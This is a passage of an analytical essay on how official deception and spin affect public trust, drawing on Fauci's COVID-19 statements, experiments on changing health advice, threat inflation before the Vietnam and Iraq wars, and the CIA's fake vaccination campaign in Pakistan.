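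Three days later the presenter Dana Bash read Fauci's words back to him on CNN (2020) and asked why he had not been straight with people. Fauci rejected the suggestion and said that nobody knew the true number. He said he had based his estimate on measles, which starts to spread when vaccination falls below 90%. Because COVID-19 was less contagious, he reasoned that its threshold should be a little lower and arrived at 85%.

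His explanation accounts for the 85% but not for the lower figures he had given before, since measles had not changed during the autumn. When Bash asked whether he had based his recommendation on polls, he conceded "a bit of that", because he wanted to encourage people to get vaccinated. He called the figure a guesstimate and gave a range of 70% to 85%. Moments later he agreed when Bash summed up his goal as 75% to 80%.

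None of these figures was necessarily false, and all but the earliest fell within the range he considered plausible. But people who heard "70 to 75 percent" would have taken it as his best estimate of the threshold for stopping the virus, without knowing that he had chosen it partly for what he thought they were ready to hear. This was spin, and it was paternalistic because it rested on his guess that a higher number would discourage people. That guess may have been wrong, since a higher threshold could also have persuaded some people that their own vaccination mattered.

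This episode is a clearer example of a concealed reason than the mask case, since Fauci disclosed the reason himself within weeks. It is less useful for measuring how such a disclosure affects trust, because the disclosure came on Christmas Eve, in the second week of the largest vaccination campaign in the country's history, and from a man whose advice on masks had already made him controversial.

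### What happens when advice visibly changes

Several research teams have tested how people react when official advice changes. The researchers did not tell participants that officials had known better all along or had hidden their reasons. The results are therefore evidence about how much trust officials lose after an honest mistake, not after exposed deception.

In *A brief forewarning intervention overcomes negative effects of salient changes*, Gretton, Meyers and colleagues (2021) ran their first study in October 2020 with 190 people in Canada and 110 in the United States. Everyone read four short passages about COVID-19 findings and guidance. One version stressed how the conclusions had changed over time, and the other how they had stayed the same. Participants then rated scientists and public health authorities on scales from 1 to 7.

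Reminders that advice had changed lowered ratings of scientists' expertise by 0.44 points and their trustworthiness by 0.36. Ratings of health authorities fell by 0.47 points for expertise and 0.31 for trustworthiness, though the last result narrowly missed statistical significance (p = .055). Canadians who were reminded were also less willing to download a contact-tracing app, averaging 2.41 on a five-point scale compared with 3.16. Americans' willingness hardly differed. Vaccination intentions did not change in either country, and more than 80% of participants already intended to get vaccinated.

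The second study tested forewarning, which means telling people in advance that advice may change, and why. Some of the 1,399 Americans in the study first read a 98-word message explaining that better evidence may emerge, so authorities who consistently follow the science will change their recommendations. The message also asked them to imagine being in the authorities' position. The table gives the average ratings.

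| Rating of health authorities, or intention | No forewarning, consistent advice | No forewarning, changed advice | Forewarning, consistent advice | Forewarning, changed advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expertise (1 to 7) | 5.30 | 4.91 | 5.01 | 5.09 |
| Trustworthiness (1 to 7) | 5.17 | 4.80 | 4.98 | 5.08 |
| Intention to get vaccinated (1 to 5) | 3.81 | 3.62 | 3.79 | 3.87 |

Reminders that the advice had changed lowered perceived trustworthiness by about a quarter of a standard deviation when participants had not been forewarned, but made no significant difference when they had. The forewarning took only half a minute to read, and it worked even though most participants already knew that the advice had changed.

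Forewarning also made authorities seem less expert when the passages stressed consistency. People who had read the forewarning rated authorities' expertise at 5.01, compared with 5.30 among those who had not. An agency that keeps telling people its advice may change could lose a little authority if the advice then stays the same.

Gretton and colleagues had no group that read neutral passages, so they can't say whether changing the advice did harm or keeping it consistent helped. They also point out that the forewarning came from researchers. People might hear the warning as an excuse if it came from an official who then revised her own advice.

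Another limit matters more when officials conceal their reasons. The message told people that recommendations change because the science changes, but a shortage had also influenced the mask advice. If officials had used this forewarning in February 2020 without mentioning the shortage, they would have given people one more misleading statement to discover. Forewarning can prepare people for honest revisions, but it doesn't protect officials who hid the real reason for their advice.

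In *When guidance changes*, Rafkin, Shreekumar and Vautrey measured whether people still learn from a source after it reverses its position. In early April 2020 they asked 1,900 Americans to estimate how many people would die of the coronavirus, with money at stake. All of them saw the CDC's latest projection, and a randomly chosen group also saw reminders that President Trump had earlier played down the threat. That group moved their estimates less towards the projection and reported lower trust in the government.

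This finding fits the earlier calculation about warnings from a doubted source, but its cause is uncertain. Gretton and colleagues note that the comparison group read neutral statements, so people may have reacted to Trump's early optimism, which they could see was wrong, rather than to the inconsistency. He was also a president whom half the country already distrusted, so he is a poor stand-in for a health agency.

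The third experiment, reported in *Shifting medical guidelines* by Lyons, Merola and Reifler, surveyed 1,263 people in the United Kingdom in November 2018, before the pandemic. Its subject, antibiotics, does not divide political parties. Doctors had long told patients to finish a course even if they felt better, but some experts had begun to argue that this was wrong. Half the participants read the old advice, and half read a message telling them to stop when they felt better.

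People largely accepted the new advice. It shifted their beliefs by 16% of the scale and their intentions by 19%, and those who deferred most to experts shifted most. It did not affect how trustworthy or expert they thought doctors and medical researchers were, but their intention to follow other medical guidelines fell by 6% of the scale, or about a third of a point on a scale from 1 to 7. Measuring only doctors' credibility would not have revealed this drop.

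Half of each group also read a caveat saying that medical evidence and guidance may change. It had no effect, which seems to contradict the success of forewarning in the American study. Placement may explain the difference, since the caveat was part of the new advice, whereas the American participants read the explanation first. The British participants also had less trust to restore, because they had not lost confidence in the experts and had not spent most of a year watching officials revise their advice on television.

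A visible change of advice seems to lower health authorities' ratings by a few tenths of a point on a seven-point scale, and sometimes not at all. In the accountant experiments, falsely denying a mistake instead of admitting it lowered the applicant's integrity rating by about two points. The settings are too different for a direct comparison, but the results suggest that people judge honest mistakes far more leniently than statements the speaker didn't believe. Nobody appears to have tested this directly by showing people the mask reversal with a scientific explanation, with an admitted shortage motive, or with both.

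### What candour costs and gains

Officials who shade the truth usually fear that the whole truth will lead people to make worse choices. Sandman, who thinks they should nearly always tell it anyway, gives a difficult example. Between 2010 and 2020, by his figures, the United States averaged fewer than 300 measles cases a year, and about one child in 20 with measles gets pneumonia. American children received nearly ten million doses of the measles vaccine a year, and about one dose in 200,000 causes a severe allergic reaction:

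300 × 1/20 = 15 cases of pneumonia a year

10,000,000 × 1/200,000 = 50 severe allergic reactions a year

Sandman concludes that for a single child in a well-vaccinated town, the vaccine was riskier than going without it. This was true only because nearly everyone else had been vaccinated. The harms from the vaccine and from measles are not equally serious, and vaccination becomes the less risky choice once measles passes 1,000 cases a year, as it did in the United States in 2025. Sandman reports that almost nobody in medicine would explain any of this to a hesitant parent, and that one doctor told him it would be malpractice. Explaining it might lead parents to refuse the vaccine, and if enough of them did, going without it would no longer be less risky.

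In *Transparent communication about negative features of COVID-19 vaccines decreases acceptance but increases trust* (2021), Michael Bang Petersen and colleagues report experiments with more than 13,000 Americans and Danes. Participants read a description of a vaccine that was vague and reassuring, detailed its good features, or detailed its drawbacks. Openness about the drawbacks made people less willing to take the vaccine but raised their trust in health authorities. The vague description did not make people more willing, and it lowered trust and encouraged belief in conspiracy theories.

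Officials are right to expect that candour about a vaccine's drawbacks will make people less willing to take it. But vagueness about them lowered trust without making people more willing. The experiments measured only immediate reactions. An agency that needs people to take a vaccine this month might still prefer not to mention its drawbacks, while one that will be issuing advice for decades has more use for the trust that candour builds.

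In *Negative consequences of failing to communicate uncertainties during a pandemic* (2022), Eleonore Batteux and colleagues tested how people react when official advice is contradicted. British participants read an announcement about a COVID-19 vaccine that was either confident or open about what scientists did not know, then read information that conflicted with it. People who had read the confident version reacted worse to the contradiction, so admitting uncertainty gave some protection. In this experiment too, the contradiction showed only that the government in the story had been too sure of itself, not that it had lied. Quillette accuses the CDC of similar overconfidence.

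Other findings on uncertainty are mixed, according to the review of earlier research by Lyons and colleagues. News stories that mentioned a study's limitations made scientists and journalists seem more credible. Giving a range for future sea-level rise, such as one to seven feet, increased trust, but the gain disappeared when the message added that storms might unpredictably worsen the effects. Uncertainty about a hypothetical vaccine's risks and benefits made people less willing to take it, and telling them that such uncertainty was normal did not help. People may accept uncertainty more easily when it has limits and they can still tell what to do.

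The philosopher Byron Hyde argues in *Lying increases trust in science* (2025) that openness about good news raises trust, but openness about bad news, such as conflicts of interest or failed studies, lowers it. It would follow that scientists could gain trust by hiding bad news, though Hyde does not recommend this. He thinks the underlying problem is that people idealise science and are disappointed by the reality, and he wants schools and scientists to teach a more accurate picture.

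Petersen and colleagues' results count against the general claim, because their participants trusted health authorities more after hearing bad news about a vaccine. The kind of bad news may explain the difference. Disclosing a vaccine's drawback makes the authority look honest, but a scientist who discloses a conflict of interest also gives people a reason to trust her less, because the bad news is about her. When an agency admits that its advice depends partly on a shortage, the effect on trust is probably somewhere in between.

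Hyde's paradox also depends on nobody finding out, and in the advertising experiments late disclosure did much more damage than early disclosure. Sandman also objects that health professionals want people's trust without earning it. He writes that people can trust health professionals as a child trusts a parent, to say what they think is best for the child to believe. People who trust them in this way have benevolence-based trust but little integrity-based trust.

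Candid advice also has to include the awkward facts. In February 2020 an official could have said that trials of masks against influenza had been disappointing, that nobody knew whether the new virus was different, and that hospitals were running short and needed masks first. Some people would have bought masks anyway, and the shortage might have got worse. But many Americans also bought or made masks despite the confident official advice against it.

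### Trust since 2020

American trust in scientists and health bodies has fallen since the start of the pandemic. Sandman writes that the mask episode reduced trust, but he offers no data and admits that before COVID he had little evidence for his long-held view that such lies erode trust. Fauci, who was well placed to notice the problem but could not measure it, also said in 2020 that the mixed message had helped to sow distrust.

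The Pew Research Center regularly asks Americans how much confidence they have in scientists to act in the public's best interests, which comes close to measuring benevolence-based trust. The table shows the share with at least a fair amount of confidence. Pew counts people who lean towards a party as supporters of that party.

| Group | April 2020 | October 2023 | October 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
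| All adults | 87% | 73% | 76% |
| Republicans | 85% | 61% | 66% |
| Democrats | 91% | 86% | 88% |

Trust in doctors fell further. In *Trust in Physicians and Hospitals During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (2024), Roy Perlis and colleagues used a large series of surveys in all 50 states, now known as CHIP50. The share of adults with "a lot" of trust in physicians and hospitals dropped from 71.5% in April 2020 to 40.1% in January 2024. This is a stricter test of trust than Pew's, so the two falls are not directly comparable.

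The fall in trust is hard to explain by the mask advice alone. Trust was very high in both series in April 2020, after the CDC had reversed its advice. Pew still found 84% confidence in scientists in November 2020, months after Fauci had talked publicly about the shortage. Most of the fall came later. It could be a delayed reaction, as people heard politicians and commentators retell the story, but it could also reflect other events, including school closures, employer vaccine mandates, and infections among vaccinated people. April 2020 may also be a misleading baseline, because people often rally behind their institutions early in a crisis.

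The difference between the parties also makes it hard to estimate how much the deception reduced confidence. Between April 2020 and October 2024, confidence fell by 19 points among Republicans and 3 among Democrats. Supporters of both parties heard the same advice and explanations, so the 16-point gap does not measure the deception's effect. It shows only that something affected Republicans much more. The influence of political leaders is an obvious possible cause, since on the day the CDC recommended masks, Trump announced that he would not wear one.

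More recent polls make the trend even harder to interpret. KFF, a health policy research organisation, found in January 2026 that fewer than half of Americans trusted the CDC for information about vaccines, compared with 63% in September 2023. Much of the latest fall was among Democrats, after Robert F. Kennedy Jr., a longtime critic of vaccines, became health secretary. Few of them probably lost trust because of what Fauci said about masks in 2020. The overall figure for trust in the CDC now combines two groups who turned against the agency at different times, under different leaders and for different reasons.

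Asking people why they lost trust seems more direct. Gillian SteelFisher and colleagues did so in *Trust In US Federal, State, And Local Public Health Agencies During COVID-19* (2023), using a national survey from February 2022. People with less trust in the agencies mainly said that the recommendations had been inconsistent and influenced by politics. Both complaints could refer to the mask advice. But someone who calls the advice inconsistent might mean that officials lied, that they corrected a mistake, or that the president and the CDC contradicted each other. People may also choose a reason that fits the distrust they already feel, particularly one they have often heard from politicians they support.

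## Exaggerated threats before wars

Governments have also exaggerated foreign dangers to win support for wars. Historians have had decades to study some of these cases. Because the wars ended differently, comparing them gives some idea of whether people forgive a deception when the result is good.

In *Why Leaders Lie*, the political scientist John Mearsheimer distinguishes strategic lies, which leaders tell for the good of the country, from selfish lies, which they tell to protect themselves or their friends. He counts the lies that American presidents told before the Second World War, Vietnam and Iraq as strategic. History News Network's *When Do Leaders Fearmonger?* describes the usual reasoning. A leader sees a threat that the public doesn't, doubts that honest argument will convince people, and decides to "deceive them for their own good". In 1950, for example, the Truman administration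 wanted a large increase in defence spending but did not expect the public to support it fully, so officials thought a "psychological scare campaign" was necessary.

The leaders see these deceptions as benevolent. The deceptions are also paternalistic, because some citizens who knew the facts would rather live with the danger than fight.

### Whether victory excuses a lie

Mearsheimer thinks voters rarely punish leaders for lying about foreign policy. In his view, "success excuses lying, or at least makes it tolerable", and he expects people to be angry mainly about the failure when a policy fails. John Schuessler takes a similar view in his 2015 book *Deceit on the Road to War*. In a 2017 roundtable on the book (McAllister, Caverley and colleagues, *Roundtable, Volume IX, No. 21*), Schuessler describes deception as a calculated risk that backfires if the war goes badly. He says the presidents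 he studied largely got away with it, or would have if their wars had ended in decisive victory.

Franklin Roosevelt and Lyndon Johnson both misdescribed incidents at sea. In September 1941, a German submarine fired on the USS *Greer* in the North Atlantic. The navy told Roosevelt that the Germans may not have known the ship was American, but he told the public that the attack was an unmistakable act of aggression. In August 1964, two American destroyers in the Gulf of Tonkin reported an attack by North Vietnamese boats, two days after a real clash there. The reported attack almost certainly never happened, but Johnson's administration presented it as fact. Within days Congress authorised him to use force, with only two senators voting against.

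The United States won World War II, and historians have judged Roosevelt's deceptions much less harshly than Johnson's. The Vietnam War went badly, and "credibility gap" became a common phrase for the difference between what Johnson's administration said about the war and what people believed. Joshua Rovner, one of the reviewers, writes that Johnson's deception worked at first but later ruined his presidency.

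The contrast fits Mearsheimer's theory but is weak evidence for it. Nazi Germany was as dangerous as Roosevelt said, and Mearsheimer thinks Roosevelt was right to lie. Johnson would have lost support as the death toll rose even if he had been candid from the start. The historian David Greenberg points out that the early air strikes were popular anyway, so it isn't clear that Johnson gained much from the deception.

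A deception can also stay hidden until it no longer matters politically. To end the Cuban missile crisis, John F. Kennedy secretly agreed to remove American missiles from Turkey, and his administration denied it. The public did not learn the truth for more than 30 years, according to History News Network.

Dan Reiter is the main critic of the idea that democratic leaders can easily mislead people into war. His *A Closer Look at Case Studies on Democracy, Selection Effects, and Victory* (2010) summarises a theory he developed with Allan Stam, which holds that elected leaders mostly start wars they expect to win because they are likely to lose office if they lose. Open debate also gives them better information about their chances. Reiter and Stam found that, since the early nineteenth century, democracies had won the wars they started more often than other states had. In later work, Reiter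 extended the argument to lies. He expects democracies to expose lies and punish them so heavily that lying isn't worthwhile.

Schuessler's article *The Deception Dividend* argues that this theory sometimes fails. A leader who wants a war that will be hard to win has a reason to avoid open debate, and can do so by deceiving people about who is to blame for the fighting. Reiter accepts that secrecy is a problem for his theory, because leaders sometimes have to plan a war in secret to keep a military advantage.

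Both sides expect voters to punish a leader who loses a war. They disagree about whether voters will also punish the lie, especially after a victory. If Mearsheimer and Schuessler are right, a leader's decision to lie depends heavily on his chance *p* of winning:

expected loss = *p* × loss after victory + (1 − *p*) × loss after defeat

Suppose an exposed lie would reduce a leader's public support by 2 points after a victory and 20 after a defeat. If he is 90% sure of winning, he expects to lose 3.8 points. If the real chance is 50%, the expected loss is 11 points, nearly three times as much. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how overconfidence about a war could lead him to underestimate the political risk of lying. George W. Bush's administration expected to defeat Iraq quickly and easily.

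Deception can also reduce a leader's chance of getting the victory he needs to excuse it. Johnson's defence secretary, Robert McNamara, argued against calling up the reserves because it would cause considerable debate. Jonathan Caverley, another reviewer, thinks Johnson fought the war in a way that kept support broad but made winning harder.

Neither side had tested how voters react. Mearsheimer says he doesn't test his claims systematically. Schuessler's book covers three American wars, and Greenberg objects that it leaves out cases where opposition stopped a president, such as Barack Obama's decision not to bomb Syria in 2013.

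### How voters react to a misleading president

Sarah Maxey (2021), in *Limited Spin*, ran three survey experiments about presidents who mislead the public over military action, through either deceit (outright lies) or spin. The first tested whether people punish presidents for misinformation at all, and whether they punish deceit and spin equally. The second tested whether the punishment depends on the type of threat, what people think the president intended, and how the operation turns out. The third took account of political parties.

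Presidents lost support for their policies when the misinformation was exposed. Success reduced this loss but did not eliminate it, so Mearsheimer is right that winning helps, but he is wrong if he means that it prevents any loss. Presidents also lost support when they used spin, although Mearsheimer had written that spin and concealment "cause hardly a word of protest" in everyday life and that people see them as legitimate in domestic politics. People may tolerate spin about the economy because an opponent usually answers it with more spin, whereas a president describing a foreign threat often has information that nobody else can check.

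Maxey also found that people punish presidents for mistakes. This makes it harder to tell how much of the support lost after a false claim is exposed is a response to deception, since the president would have lost some of it even if he had believed the claim. Similarly, in the experiments on the tax accountant, people became equally reluctant to take a risk on the accountant whether she had made a mistake or cheated. Support for a policy may depend largely on whether the facts justify it. If a threat turns out not to exist, voters lose the main reason for the war even if the president was sincere.

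These experiments measured short-term losses in support for what the president was doing. They did not measure whether people would believe his next warning, so they could miss some of the damage a lie does.

Political loyalty greatly affected who could mislead safely. According to Maxey, Republican presidents who mainly care about their own supporters have the most leeway. That leeway depends on both the president's party and the voters he needs, so it doesn't mean that Republicans in general approve of lying. A president who has to win over the other party's voters, or pass a bill with its help, would have less leeway.

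A fall in a president's average approval can overstate the political damage to him. Suppose an exposed lie lowers his approval by 10 points among all voters but not at all among those who choose his party's candidates. Few of his allies in Congress will then have a reason to abandon him. In the essay *Public Beliefs about the Role of Military Force*, Maxey (2025) argues that in American politics today, a president opposed by most of the public suffers little political harm unless his opponents include people from his own party.

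Voters also differ in how they feel about lying in general. Yarhi-Milo and Ribar (2023), in *Who Punishes Leaders for Lying About the Use of Force?*, expected people to judge a president by the standards they apply in their own lives. They measured participants' Machiavellianism, a tendency to manipulate and deceive others, and self-monitoring, a tendency to manage strategically how one appears to others. Participants then read a story about a president who lied about military force.

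Most people were willing to punish him. Those who scored high on either trait were much less willing than those who scored low, and in some cases did not punish him at all. Yarhi-Milo and Ribar also estimated how much of this difference came from beliefs about whether lying is morally acceptable, and concluded that these beliefs drove people's reactions. This conclusion is less certain than the other findings because researchers can't randomly assign personalities as they can stories, so people who score high on these traits may differ in other ways that also make them lenient.

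The result helps explain why people can disagree so much after a deception is exposed. Some think the president broke a rule that they try to keep themselves, while others think he did what anyone would do in his position. An apology would mean little to the second group, who don't think he did much wrong.

### What leaders claimed about Iraq

The United States and Britain invaded Iraq in March 2003, mainly on the grounds that Saddam Hussein had chemical and biological weapons and was trying to get nuclear ones. They found no such weapons. The Iraq Survey Group, which had more than a thousand people searching for them, reported in September 2004 that Iraq had been essentially free of militarily significant stocks since the mid-1990s.

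People still disagree about how much of the case for war was dishonest. Mearsheimer accuses the Bush administration of four lies:

- Key officials said they knew with complete certainty that Iraq had the weapons.
- They said they had foolproof evidence that Saddam was closely allied with Osama bin Laden.
- They implied that Saddam was partly responsible for the attacks of September 11, 2001.
- They said they were still open to a peaceful solution when they had already decided on war.

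The first accusation is about certainty, so it could be true even if every official believed that the weapons existed. Schuessler accepts that Bush and his top aides may have believed the faulty intelligence, especially as the September 11 attacks had made them more willing to trust weak evidence. He accuses them of overselling, which means making unclear intelligence look clear and an uncertain threat look imminent.

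In September 2002, the British government published a dossier on Iraq's weapons. In the foreword, Prime Minister Tony Blair wrote that intelligence had established "beyond doubt" that Saddam Hussein was still producing chemical and biological weapons. The Butler review of 2004 found that the dossier had not made clear how limited the intelligence was, but it found no evidence of deliberate distortion. The Chilcot inquiry reported in 2016 that the government had presented the threat "with a certainty that was not justified".

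John Chilcot later told members of parliament that he did not think Blair had knowingly said anything false. But he also said that a leader damages politics by going beyond the facts to make a case. On this reading, Blair's main fault was concealing uncertainty, as American health officials did with masks. The consequences in Blair's case were far worse, and only the government had access to the underlying intelligence.

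By 2005, a majority of Americans believed that the Bush administration had deliberately misled the public about Iraqi weapons of mass destruction. The failure to find any did not prove this. Leaders who call a danger probable can be wrong without seeming dishonest, but the administration had claimed to be certain, which made an honest mistake harder to believe.

Some doubts were public before the invasion. Kaufmann's *Threat Inflation and the Failure of the Marketplace of Ideas* argues that democratic debate failed to challenge Bush's case even though information exposing its weaknesses was available. Greenberg argues that there was more debate than Kaufmann suggests, citing commentators who opposed the war and reporters who quoted sceptical weapons experts. He concludes that the wrong side won the argument. Either way, people who had heard the doubts and dismissed them had a reason to blame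 the administration later, because that was easier than admitting they had ignored a warning.

### Missing weapons, casualties and a long war

By the time a majority of Americans thought Bush had misled them, the insurgency in Iraq was growing, more American soldiers were dying, and the war had no clear end. Any of these could have turned people against the war and made them more willing to believe that Bush had misled them.

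The war in Afghanistan is a point of comparison because it lasted much longer than the Iraq war but was a response to a real attack. Maxey compiles the polls on both wars.

| | Afghanistan | Iraq |
|---|---|---|
| Support at the start | 90% (October 2001) | 72% (March 2003) |
| Main justification | An attack on the United States | Weapons that Iraq did not have |
| Belief that the war was a mistake | A minority throughout | 50% by 2005 |
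| Approval of the decision to withdraw | 62% (2021) | 75% (2011) |

The length of the wars alone can't explain the difference, since at no point in the 20-year war in Afghanistan did a majority of Americans call it a mistake. Casualties could explain some of it, because far more Americans had died in Iraq than in Afghanistan by the end of 2005. The Iraq war also started with less support, lacked United Nations approval and caused protests around the world. The comparison therefore suggests that a false justification matters, but it can't show how much.

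The missing weapons and the military deaths probably each made the other more damaging to support for the war. According to the research Maxey cites, Americans' reaction to military casualties depended on whether they thought the war was legitimate and likely to succeed. People may still think a war worthwhile if soldiers die removing a real threat, but they will find that harder if the threat never existed. It may therefore be impossible to separate how much of the fall in support came from the missing weapons and how much from the casualties.

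The timing supports Mearsheimer more than his critics. The Iraq Survey Group's report, which showed that the main argument for the war was wrong, came out about a month before the presidential election of November 2004, and Bush still won. Confidence in the presidency did not fall below 50% until 2005, and the clearest loss came as the war dragged on. But many things affect elections, and some of Bush's supporters may have believed the mistake was honest until later reporting changed their minds.

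History News Network suggests that Bush's deception would probably have worked if he had won a stunning victory, as his father did against Iraq in 1991. It quotes the columnist Richard Cohen, who wrote in November 2005 that one could "almost forgive" Bush if the war had produced a better and more democratic Middle East. Cohen's phrase "false or mistaken pretenses" suggests that the difference mattered little to him.

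The wars in Afghanistan and Iraq were both long, but only the threat from Afghanistan was real. To isolate the effect of the deception, researchers would also need a quick victory over a threat that people later learned was false. Roosevelt's war doesn't qualify, because it was long and the threat was real. Maxey's experiment on successful operations comes closest, and it suggests that a quick victory in Iraq would have spared Bush much, but not all, of the anger.

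Even a severe loss of trust would have come too late to stop the invasion of Iraq. Congress authorised the war with 296 votes in the House and 77 in the Senate. By 2005, most Americans wanted a timetable for withdrawal, but combat troops stayed until 2011. Because exposure can change public opinion much faster than policy, a leader who needs public support for one particular decision may get that decision and keep it in place, even if people later regret having believed him.

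### Which effects lasted

Many commentators expected the Iraq War to make Americans turn away from the world, an effect people had called "Vietnam syndrome" after the Vietnam War. Maxey finds no clear evidence that Iraq or Afghanistan had that effect. The table shows several of the poll results she reports.

| Share of Americans who | Before | 2001–2003 | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had confidence in the presidency | 42% (2000) | 58% (2002) | Below 50% (2005) |
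| Had confidence in the military | 64% (2000) | 82% (2003) | Still high in 2021 |
| Thought it necessary to give up some civil liberties to curb terrorism | 34% (1995–97) | 60% (September 2001) | 27% (2009) |
| Considered spreading democracy a very important goal | 29% (1998) | 34% (2002) | Below 20% (2021) |
| Would send troops to stop a genocide | – | 77% (2002) | 77% (2018) |

People seem to have learned fairly specific lessons. They lost interest in spreading democracy, which the wars had failed to do, but remained willing to use force for other purposes. Bush had also justified the invasion by citing Saddam's cruelty to his own people, and human rights advocates such as Gareth Evans, a former Australian foreign minister, feared that this would discredit the idea of protecting people from their own governments. American opinion on genocide did not bear out that fear. When NATO intervened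 in Libya in 2011, 63% of registered voters said that American action there was completely different from Iraq.

The effect on institutions was less even. Confidence in Congress fell from 30% in 2004 to 7% in 2014, while confidence in the military stayed high. The gap between confidence in the military and average confidence in the presidency and Congress grew from 30 points in 2000 to 56 in 2014, and was still 45 in 2024. Maxey thinks evidence of deception over Iraq helped widen the gap. But the 2008 financial crisis and years of fighting between the parties also occurred in this period, so the figures don't show how much of the change was due to the war.

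Leaders made use of the difference. Maxey and her colleague Michael Kenwick studied presidential speeches about the two wars and found that presidents were more likely to mention military advisers when they had bad news. Bush did so more often as American deaths rose. A leader who has lost credibility can borrow it from someone people still trust, but a general who vouches for a failing strategy may later have to share the blame. So far the military's reputation seems to have survived, and a political scientist Maxey cites suggests that the public held civilian leaders responsible for how the wars turned out.

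### Whether people believed later warnings

In Maxey's polls, Americans remained willing to act against threats, but the polls did not measure whether they believed their leaders about those threats. People who are asked about sending troops to stop a genocide have to assume that the genocide is happening. They could support sending troops and still doubt the next president who says that a genocide has begun.

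Opinion on Iran gives a slightly better test, because Iran, like Iraq, was accused of seeking nuclear weapons. Since pollsters first asked in 2006, more than 60% of Americans have supported using force to stop its nuclear development. Americans who had recently learned that Iraq had no such weapons evidently still took a similar warning seriously. However, Iran openly enriched uranium and international inspectors had visited its plants, so people did not have to rely on their president's word. This suggests that a discredited source can still persuade people when others confirm the facts.

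In August 2013, a chemical attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people. British intelligence considered it highly likely that the Syrian government was responsible, and the prime minister, David Cameron, asked parliament to support military action in principle. Members voted against him by 285 to 272. During the debate, Cameron said that Iraq had poisoned the well of public opinion.

Distrust of intelligence was only one reason for the defeat. Some members wanted to wait for United Nations inspectors, and others accepted that Syria's government had carried out the attack but doubted that missiles would help. They may have learned from Iraq that wars in the Middle East are hard to control, a lesson that would have been sensible even if Blair had been right about the weapons. In the United States, only 19% of the public had supported air strikes to overthrow the Syrian government. Maxey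 treats this figure as evidence of doubts about regime change, and it is little evidence of whether people believed what they heard about Syria.

In the months before February 2022, American and British officials warned that Russia was preparing to invade Ukraine. Many in other European governments were unconvinced, and some recalled Iraq. A week before the invasion, Antony Blinken, the American secretary of state, addressed these doubts at the UN Security Council, where Colin Powell had presented the case against Iraq as secretary of state in 2003. Blinken acknowledged that earlier intelligence had turned out to be wrong, and said he had come to prevent a war, not to start one.

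Russia's invasion of Ukraine proved the American warnings right, but the doubts about them had more than one cause. France's most senior military officer said afterwards that French intelligence had expected the cost of conquering Ukraine to deter Russia. The French might have reached this different view of Russia's interests even if nobody had misled them about Iraq. The Americans also released unusually detailed intelligence about Russian plans. If they did so partly because they no longer expected others to take their word, then Iraq meant they had to show more evidence, even where it did not stop people from believing them.

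## Whether distrust spreads to others and changes behaviour

When Antony Blinken warned about Ukraine in 2022, he had to answer for the case against Iraq that someone else had presented at the United Nations in 2003. This kind of spillover is a serious problem because people can't prevent it through their own honesty.

Distrust can spread from a liar to a group he belongs to. A patient who catches his doctor in a lie may think worse of that doctor, of the hospital or of doctors in general, depending on which group he thinks the doctor represents. Learning about a deceptive tactic can also make people distrust others who might use it. People who discover that a citizens' group was a company in disguise may suspect genuine citizens' groups of the same thing. Sometimes an institution's opponents spread the distrust. A newspaper that already dislikes a health agency will present one official's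 lie as typical, and readers who would not have concluded that themselves may believe it.

### The fake vaccination campaign in Pakistan

In early 2011 the CIA suspected that Osama bin Laden was living in a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan. It wanted DNA from the children there to compare with that of his sister, who had died in Boston. It recruited a Pakistani doctor, Shakil Afridi, to run a hepatitis B vaccination campaign as cover. The health workers he hired did not know its real purpose. They began in a poor part of the city in March and moved to the suburb around the compound a few weeks later. It is still unclear whether they obtained any DNA. American forces killed bin Laden in May, and on July 11 the *Guardian* revealed the ruse.

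Islamist groups in Pakistan had claimed for years that polio vaccination was a foreign plot to sterilise Muslims. The Pakistani Taliban could now cite a real plot, and they intensified their propaganda. A religious edict of June 2012 warned that polio workers could be spies and gave Afridi as the example.

Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann (2021), in *In Vaccines We Trust?*, estimated the effect on vaccination with difference-in-differences. They used a household survey of 18,795 children born between January 2010 and July 2012, from districts with 97% of Pakistan's population. Two facts about each child determined how much the news could have affected the parents' decision:

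- When the child was born. Most children who received polio vaccine had their first dose within three months of birth. The parents of a child born in January 2011 had therefore usually decided before the news came out, while the parents of a child born in August had not.
- Where the child lived. In some districts more than 20% of voters had backed a coalition of Islamist parties in 2008, compared with 3% nationally. The coalition's voters tended to sympathise with the Taliban, so parents in these districts were more likely to hear the propaganda and to believe it.

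In simplified form, the model is

vaccinated = *β* × (born after exposure) × (Islamist support) + birth month + district + age + other controls

The birth-month and district terms remove nationwide changes and lasting local differences, so *β* is the extra change in vaccination for each standard deviation of Islamist support. The table shows this change in percentage points. The last two columns come from a separate model that let the effect differ by sex.

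| First dose of vaccine | Average rate | Change, all children | Change, boys | Change, girls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polio | 42.0% | −5.8 | −4.5 | −7.3 |
| Diphtheria, pertussis and tetanus | 45.3% | −5.4 | −3.9 | −7.0 |
| Measles | 27.8% | −5.4 | −4.2 | −6.6 |

Almost none of the health workers who gave these vaccines had any connection to Afridi, so the fall is spillover. The spillover also affected other kinds of medicine. For each standard deviation increase in Islamist support, parents of sick children became 6 percentage points less likely to consult the formal medical sector, which 92% normally did. Mothers became 3.8 percentage points more likely to give birth with a traditional birth attendant, from an average of 33%.

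The working paper describes the fall in vaccination as 12% to 20% for each standard deviation of Islamist support. The published version, Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann (2022), in *In Vaccines We Trust?*, gives 23% to 39%. Both describe the same result, but the larger figures compare a district at the 90th percentile of Islamist support with one at the 10th. Dividing one pair of figures by the other shows how far apart two such districts are:

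23 ÷ 12 ≈ 39 ÷ 20 ≈ 1.9 standard deviations

For polio, that is a difference of 1.9 × 5.8, or about 11 percentage points. Both figures measure how much more vaccination fell in some districts than in others, not how much it fell across Pakistan. The method would therefore miss a fall that was the same everywhere, but there is little sign of one. In the quarter of districts with the least Islamist support, children of the same age were about as likely to have had their vaccines after the exposure as before it.

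### How far to believe the estimate

The estimate assumes that, without the news, vaccination rates in districts with high and low Islamist support would have followed parallel trends. Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann checked this among children born too early for the news to matter much, and found no trend in the difference between the two groups of districts. They also controlled for mothers' education, access to health care, local conflict and night-time lights, a measure of economic activity. The estimated fall in polio vaccination stayed between 4.4 and 5.9 points.

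Official records show that the number and size of vaccination drives changed no differently in districts with strong Islamist support than in other districts. This makes it less likely that fewer vaccinators, rather than fewer willing parents, produced the result. Militants began killing health workers only in July 2012, when the youngest children in the main sample were being born, and the worst of the violence was in tribal areas that the survey did not cover.

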